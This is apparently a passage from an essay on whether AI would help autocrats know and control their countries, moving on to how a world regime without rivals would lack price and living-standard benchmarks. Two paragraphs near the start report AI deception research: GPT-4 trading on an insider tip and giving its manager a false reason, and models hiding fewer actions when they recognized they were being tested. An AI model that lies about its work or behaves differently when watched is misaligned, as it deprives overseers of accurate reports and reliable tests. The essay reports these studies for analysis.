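AI could reduce the number of people who handle reports before they reach the ruler. The central government could use software to review the complaints that J. Prefecture's staff held back, without relying on officials who might protect friends accused in them. Roberts told Truex that, for this reason, AI might reduce the principal-agent problem in surveillance.

A Chinese system called Zero Trust is evidence that software can check on officials. It compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to Gunitsky. Local governments began shutting it down in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. It may also have accused innocent people, though officials would have had reason to resist it either way. A ruler can't force such a system on all his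 officials at once while he still needs them to run the country.

Replacing people entirely with AI would remove that resistance, but some sources of false information would remain. Software that reads a county's records depends on whoever enters them to do so accurately. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI then makes the problem worse, because it turns distorted reports into precise-looking scores that leaders mistake for knowledge. Sensors avoid some of this distortion, as China's pollution monitors did. Soviet planners failed because they lacked knowledge that nobody had recorded, and AI would lack such knowledge too unless it could go and find it.

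People could also use AI to flood the ruler's system with text. If a county chief uses AI to write 10,000 fake letters from contented residents, the 50 real complaints become much harder to find. Pan says nobody knows whether AI will make it cheaper for governments to sort through information, because the same models also produce much more of it.

AI officials may also misreport their own work. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary company whose manager was pressing for better results. It received an insider tip and knew the manager would disapprove of using it. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway, and it usually gave the manager a false reason. GPT-4 behaved much like a Soviet factory director given an impossible target, although it had no bonus at stake.

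A ruler can test an AI in ways that he can't test a person, such as a provincial governor. Suppose a system hides 1% of its failures. If he stages 500 failures and checks its reports, the chance that he catches it hiding at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. He can repeat the test after every update. This method works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as at work. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models took fewer hidden actions when they recognized that they were being tested.

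### Machines that carry out orders

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more worried about force. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that AI would remove that limit. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen, and that a handful of people could use without anyone else's cooperation.

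Such a force would change what a ruler needs to know. In the game by Gehlbach and colleagues, a ruler who can mobilize easily enough does so whatever the crowd does, so he doesn't need to know whether the applause is sincere. A ruler with such a force also wouldn't need to know whether his generals mean what they say, which Ceauşescu should have questioned. Amodei expects powerful AI to find people who disagree with the government even if they never say so. But a ruler with drones to follow everyone could manage with a very inaccurate list of these people.

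A ruler who relied on AI might also lose interest in how well the country was run. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued that oil makes rulers less dependent on good officials, and therefore less willing to let the press expose bad ones. AI that did most of a country's work could have the same effect. Forethought adds that strikes might become ineffective if AI could replace the strikers. A ruler who lost nothing from a strike would have little reason to find out why people were striking.

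All this is extrapolation. Amodei says that the drones used in the war in Ukraine are not fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might become possible. He also uses the danger to argue that the United States should stop selling advanced chips to China. That policy would hold back his company's Chinese competitors, though he also names AI companies like his own among those that might abuse this power.

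Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because rulers still depend on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. China's Health Code supports this argument, since a red code stopped the bank depositors in Henan only where somebody checked it.

Lian's argument is strong as long as people make the arrests, but it would be much weaker if machines could make them. We can't tell from present experience whether a ruler could build and maintain enough such machines.

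Human limits also protect people less reliably than Amodei's argument suggests. Iran's forces killed thousands of people with ordinary weapons in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to this violence, not to its cameras, and say that foreign Shia militias took part. Rulers have long used foreigners in this way because foreigners have no relatives in the crowd. Gunitsky notes that Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis, and that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down revolts.

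Replacing human officers with AI would concentrate the risk of disobedience. Suppose that each of 1,000 officers has a 5% chance of being disloyal, for unrelated reasons. About 50 will be disloyal, and the ruler can probably survive that. If he replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI system, and there is a 5% chance that somebody has tampered with the original, he has a 95% chance of a perfectly obedient force and a 5% chance that none of it will obey him. He has fewer people to watch, but misjudging any one of them could lose him the whole force.

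Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. American companies will operate the UAE's giant data centre in Abu Dhabi under American law. Last June an American export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A ruler whose administration ran on a foreign model could lose access just as suddenly. Pan makes the same point about governments that might come to depend on Chinese models.

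### Could AI keep a regime unchanged?

If advisers, officials and soldiers were all reliable machines, a regime might last far longer than any has so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make this case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do. Their argument has three parts:

1. AGI could preserve an institution's goals without the small changes that creep in when each generation teaches the next.
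2. It could carry out those goals in new situations, without officials who have aims of their own.
3. It could protect the institution from disruption.

The first part is the easiest to defend, because computers already copy data almost perfectly. Suppose a stored set of goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted each year. If the institution keeps three copies in different places and every year replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two, it loses the original only if two are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a million. But storing goals exactly doesn't guarantee that an AI will follow them, and the second part depends on engineers solving that problem.

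*AGI and Lock-in* also discusses copying whole human minds into computers, which no one can do today. If this became possible, a regime could keep consulting a copy of its founder after he died.

Finnveden and colleagues list what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological change that favours new values. Several of these also corrected rulers' errors. Mao's death, for example, cleared the way for abolishing the communes. An institution that preserved his judgement along with his goals might have kept the communes.

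A defender of the lock-in argument can reply that a competent AI would have noticed that the communes were failing and replaced them with something that served Mao's goals better. That is plausible if the institution preserves only broad goals, such as national strength, and lets the AI follow the evidence on everything else. But rulers often treat particular beliefs about the world as part of their ideology, as Mao's government did with close planting. The institution would have to decide in advance which beliefs the AI could revise. Protecting too many would preserve the institution's mistakes, but an AI that could revise too many might conclude that the regime itself was a mistake.

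When Truex asked Pan and Roberts how AI would affect the balance between autocrats and their people, neither thought it was bound to favour one side. Both recalled that people once expected social media to spread democracy. It helped protesters to organize, but governments also learned to use it for repression. Roberts expects a similar "cat and mouse game" with AI, in which people learn what the government monitors and change their behaviour. She also thinks AI could do some of the work of the civic groups that China has suppressed, such as searching millions of government documents for signs of corruption.

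Their doubts apply best to a future in which citizens also have useful AI. Amodei fears that citizens won't have it, or that their AI will be much weaker than the government's. Pan takes some comfort from China's open-weight models, which people can run and modify without the developer's permission. If Chinese developers stopped releasing such models and obeyed the government, she said, it would be very hard to imagine people using these tools autonomously.

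## A world regime with no rivals to compare itself with

Every dictatorship discussed so far shared the world with other states. Its planners could look up foreign prices, and its subjects could find out that people elsewhere lived better. Foreign prices, technology, statistics and living standards are external benchmarks against which a regime or its subjects can judge its results. A government ruling the whole world would have no external benchmarks. No such government has existed, so the evidence consists of economic theory, a novel and a few countries that were nearly isolated.

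### What a regime learns from its rivals

Rivals show a regime what works. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360. The decision kept Soviet engineers several years behind, but spared them many designs that would have failed. Foreign figures can also expose false official ones, as the American embassy's air-quality readings did in Beijing. Even China's censorship software improves when engineers train it on posts from people outside the censors' reach.

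War is the harshest of these tests. The Red Army attacked Finland in November 1939 and lost more than 100,000 men to a far smaller army. Stalin had purged thousands of officers two years earlier, and frightened subordinates could hide the damage from him until the Finns exposed it. He then replaced his defence minister and brought back some of the purged officers.

A rival can also be a bad benchmark. Crooked Timber's *New Ideas From Dead Political Systems* argues that the original Soviet mistake was to treat America as the competitor to beat. Khrushchev's promise to match American meat consumption supports this, since it led Riazan to slaughter its herds. Without America as a rival, he might have set a target that farms could meet.

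### Borrowed prices

Mises had argued that a state owning every mine and factory could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. In *Socialism*, he explained the Soviet Union's survival by saying that its rulers based their calculations on prices formed in capitalist countries and so had not yet faced the problem. He said the same of Nazi Germany in *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation Under Socialism*, a later chapter available on Econlib. His pure case was a socialist community that "embraces the whole world", and he expected any attempt to create one to end in chaos, with society dissolving into tiny self-sufficient groups.

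Murray Rothbard, an American follower of Mises, extended the argument to private owners in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. He imagines a Jones Company that makes a part in one plant and turns it into a finished product in another. The first plant spends 100 ounces of gold. The second spends another 15 and sells the product for 140. The company gains 25 ounces, and its owner wants to know which plant earned them.

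If other firms sell the same part for 103 ounces, the owner can work out what each plant earns. The first plant turned 100 ounces into 103, a return of 3%. The second used the part, worth 103 ounces, and other inputs worth 15, and gained 22 on the total of 118, or about 19%. (The book prints 29%.) If a normal return is 5%, he should consider closing the first plant and buying the part. But if nobody else makes the part, he has to invent a price. If he sets it at 115 ounces, the first plant appears to earn 15% and the second less than 8%, so he may expand the wrong one.

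A single owner of everything would have this difficulty with every part and machine. Rothbard concluded that "One Big Cartel" could not avoid severe losses and "would quickly break asunder". *The Forgotten Contribution*, a 2004 article about his work, quotes his point that a single socialist bloc can consult the world market but a world socialist state cannot.

Rothbard's reasons for expecting a breakup apply to a company but not to a world government. A cartel falls apart because outsiders can offer its workers better wages, and its own members can leave to do the same. A world government has no outsiders and can forbid anyone to leave. Rothbard also observed that fear of losses doesn't restrain state officials. His argument therefore gives good reason to expect a world regime to waste resources, but little reason to think it would fall.

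### The Soviet bloc's price list

The best evidence that planners relied on foreign prices comes from Comecon, the trade organization of the Soviet Union and its allies. Its members based the prices they charged one another on capitalist market prices, with the swings smoothed out, according to Nenovsky and Marinova's *Bulgarian Economists on the Development of an Independent Basis for Price Formation* (2026). *Price Policy in COMECON Intra-Bloc Trade*, a declassified NATO paper, reports that until 1975 they fixed prices for five years at a time, using average world prices from the previous five years. They then began updating the oil price every year, soon using a five-year moving average, according to the encyclopedia article *Council for Mutual Economic Assistance*.

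Prices borrowed in this way lag behind world prices. If the world price of a barrel of oil jumps from 3 rubles to 12 and stays there, a five-year average rises to 4.8 rubles after one year and 6.6 after two, and reaches 12 only after five. Until then, Comecon's factories have too little reason to save oil.

From 1958, economists in the bloc tried to design prices of their own. The Bulgarians were especially keen because they sold food, which was cheap on world markets, and bought machines, which were expensive. In 1967 Stefan Stoilov, who worked in Comecon's secretariat, cited Hungarian research showing that Bulgarian farming cost 32% more than the Comecon average and Bulgarian machine-building 59% more. Bulgaria should therefore have specialized in food, but at Comecon's prices its machinery exports were about 40% more profitable.

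Comecon gave up the idea in 1971. The Bulgarian economist Jacques Aroyo, who had supported it, explained three years later that new prices would have disrupted existing trade and upset every member's balance of payments. The British economist Peter Wiles once asked Polish planners what they would do without a capitalist world to copy. "We'll cross that bridge when we come to it," they answered, according to Colectivo Burbuja's *Mises and Rothbard on Communist Prices*.

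Comecon's failure to set its own prices doesn't prove that planners can't do so, because any new price list would have enriched some members at the expense of others, and the losers could object. A world government could impose a list, but it would still need accurate cost figures to make a good one.

It is also unclear how much the borrowed prices mattered. *Foreign Trade Prices in the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance* (Hewett 2011) finds little evidence that they influenced what the members traded. If planners settled the quantities first and used prices mainly to work out the bill, losing foreign prices would have harmed them less than Mises thought. Colectivo Burbuja, which is hostile to Mises, regards his appeal to foreign prices as a feeble attempt to explain away the decades in which communist economies grew.

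### Subjects lose their benchmark too

The economist Bryan Caplan considered what foreign comparisons do to a regime's subjects and future leaders. The argument of Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A totalitarian regime is safest if its people know nothing of other countries.
2. A closed country falls behind its rivals in wealth and weapons.
3. To keep up, the regime has to let some people learn from abroad, including future leaders. Some of them lose faith in the system.
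4. A world regime has nobody to keep up with, so it can stay closed for ever.

Caplan included the third step in his highlights from the chapter (Econlib 2005). This step fits the Soviet Union well. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped Gorbachev free the press, had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin visited a Houston supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people.

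80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's case that past totalitarian regimes ended either because foreigners defeated them or because later leaders softened them. A world regime can't lose a foreign war, and its next leader would have no other country to compare it with. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues similarly on The Volokh Conspiracy that a global regime could easily outlast any earlier one.

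The size of this effect depends on what people compare their lives with. Suppose people turn against a government when they live 40% worse than they think they could, and living standards fall by 1% a year. If they can see a foreign country growing by 2% a year, they turn against the government in the eighteenth year. If they can compare their lives only with those of ten years earlier, the gap never exceeds about 10%, however long the decline lasts. A sudden fall of 40% would still anger them, so a world regime would be better protected against a slow decline than against a crash.

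Comparing their country with others doesn't always turn people against their rulers. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could receive West German television were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, possibly because the programs entertained them. The East German government might have lost some support if it had managed to block the broadcasts.

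Caplan admits that his forecast involves guesswork. In a passage he reprinted in his newsletter, Bet On It, he estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring this one about.

### Orwell's harmless war

George Orwell described a regime without effective rivals in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). Three superstates fight constantly over territory at their edges, but none can conquer another. According to a forbidden book that the hero, Winston Smith, reads, rulers in earlier centuries had to respect facts because inefficient countries lost wars. Two and two might make five in politics, but for anyone designing a gun "they had to make four". Once defeat is impossible, the book argues, rulers can deny almost anything,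 as long as they prevent starvation on a scale that would cause them trouble and match the low standard of their rivals' weapons.

Orwell's rulers give up accurate information about how the country is performing but still find out who is disloyal. The book calls the Thought Police, who watch for disloyalty, the only efficient thing in the country. Part of Winston's job is to alter old newspapers. The government had forecast 145 million pairs of boots and now claims to have made 62 million, so he changes the forecast to 57 million to make the result look like a success. He thinks it likely that nobody made any boots.

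A world regime wouldn't even have to match rivals' weapons. But with no foreign enemies, it would have to blame its problems on people at home. Orwell's rulers use a permanent war to explain every shortage, and leaders in China and Iran have also blamed foreigners for their own troubles.

### Japan and North Korea

Tokugawa Japan kept itself isolated for longer than any other large country. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who held power from 1603, banned Japanese people in 1635 from travelling abroad and soon confined European trade to one Dutch post at Nagasaki. Japan fell behind Europe in guns, ships and much of science. In 1771 the doctor Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal and found that its drawings, unlike the traditional Chinese ones, matched the body.

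The shoguns stayed in power despite Japan's backwardness, a famine that killed several hundred thousand people in the 1780s, and another famine in the 1830s. American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that Japan could not match, and within fifteen years an alliance led by two large domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, had overthrown the shogunate. Caplan and Orwell would expect this sequence, because the regime was secure until a rival appeared.

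But the shoguns were never totalitarian. Merchants traded freely enough to run a rice exchange in Osaka, so Japan had market prices and isn't a test of Mises's argument. The Dutch gave the shogunate yearly reports of world news. About 260 lords governed their own domains, many with substantial forces, which gave the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū the means to rebel.

North Korea is closer to totalitarian but less isolated. It sells radios fixed to state stations, and a 2020 law allows the execution of people who distribute South Korean films. Smugglers still bring the films in, and traders do business across the Chinese border. The government has also spent heavily on missiles because it has enemies. Its survival beside a far richer South Korea suggests that an unfavourable comparison isn't enough to end a regime, but doesn't show how the government would fare with no comparison at all.

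Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, the kind of exposure Caplan thinks softens future leaders, but he has kept North Korea's system. A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a discussion of the book within Orwell's *1984*, suggests that family rule is the reason. Dictators usually remove anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves, so a milder person succeeds them, but a ruling family can choose a brutal heir. Another contributor doubts that brutality passes reliably from father to son.

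### Could provinces replace foreign countries?

A world regime could create comparisons of its own by letting provinces try different policies. China has done this for decades. Farming by individual households spread from places such as Anhui after 1978, and Shenzhen began testing foreign investment in 1980. If a trial failed, most of the country escaped the damage.

Such trials are less reliable than they look. Shaoda Wang and David Yang found in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) that more than 80% of China's policy trials took place in areas richer than average. Ambitious local leaders also put in extra resources that they could not sustain once the policy went national, to make the trials succeed. The central government didn't fully allow for either bias.

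Competition can also encourage lying. Suppose one provincial leader raises the harvest by 4% and reports 4%, while another raises it by 1% and reports 6%. The central government promotes the second leader and copies his methods. Other leaders have a reason to expose him only if their own figures are honest, and in China in 1958 few were. Sensors could check the harvests. If people could move freely, they would also leave badly run provinces for better ones, and that migration would be harder to fake than harvest figures. But they would then know that their hardships were avoidable, so the regime would have restored the benchmark it had taken from its subjects.

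Trade between provinces could also supply prices. Mises considered the case of a coal syndicate selling to an iron syndicate, and replied that they could set a real price only if each owned its own mines and works. A world regime that let its provinces own their mines and works would get better prices, but provincial leaders would then have the money to raise an army, as the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū did.

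### Old records and bad harvests

The regime would also inherit price records from before it took over. Mises accepted that old prices would help at first, but asked what use the prices of 1900 would be in 1949. In the 1850s aluminium cost more than silver, and by 1900 a new process had made it cheap enough for saucepans. A planner using the old price would have reserved the metal for jewellery. But the fewer new products and processes a regime allows, the longer its old prices stay useful. A stagnant world regime might manage with them for decades, until mines ran out or the climate changed.

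Physical results would still expose some errors, though they reveal disasters much better than waste. Crops fail and people fall ill whatever officials report, although a government may be slow to respond, as Mao's was. Mises's chapter on Econlib explains the limits of such evidence. The chemist Paul Ehrlich could find a drug for syphilis by trying hundreds, because he could see when one killed the germ and spared the patient. A planner who builds a dam can see that it produces electricity, but not whether the cement would have done more good in houses.

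A world regime would also have less help in a disaster. China and North Korea both got food from abroad during their famines, but a world government that had misjudged every province's harvest would have nobody to buy from.

### How decline could still end it

A world regime could therefore become poorer and less informed every decade without becoming less secure. Hungry villagers rarely overthrow a government that can still pay its troops, and villagers under a world regime would not know that anyone had ever lived better.

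Decline could end such a regime only if it reached the people who keep it in power. Soldiers might go unpaid, as Assad's nearly did. If machines had replaced the soldiers, the factories that made spare parts would have to fail, perhaps after years of false reports that the warehouses were full. A slow decline would give the ruler time to move resources from everyone else to his troops, so the regime would fall only if he noticed the decline too late or had nothing left to move.

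The regime could also split. This would require a province with enough food and weapons to survive alone, and a provincial leader who expected to gain more by leaving than by waiting for promotion. If the province broke away, the world would again have two governments, and people under each could compare their lives with those under the other.
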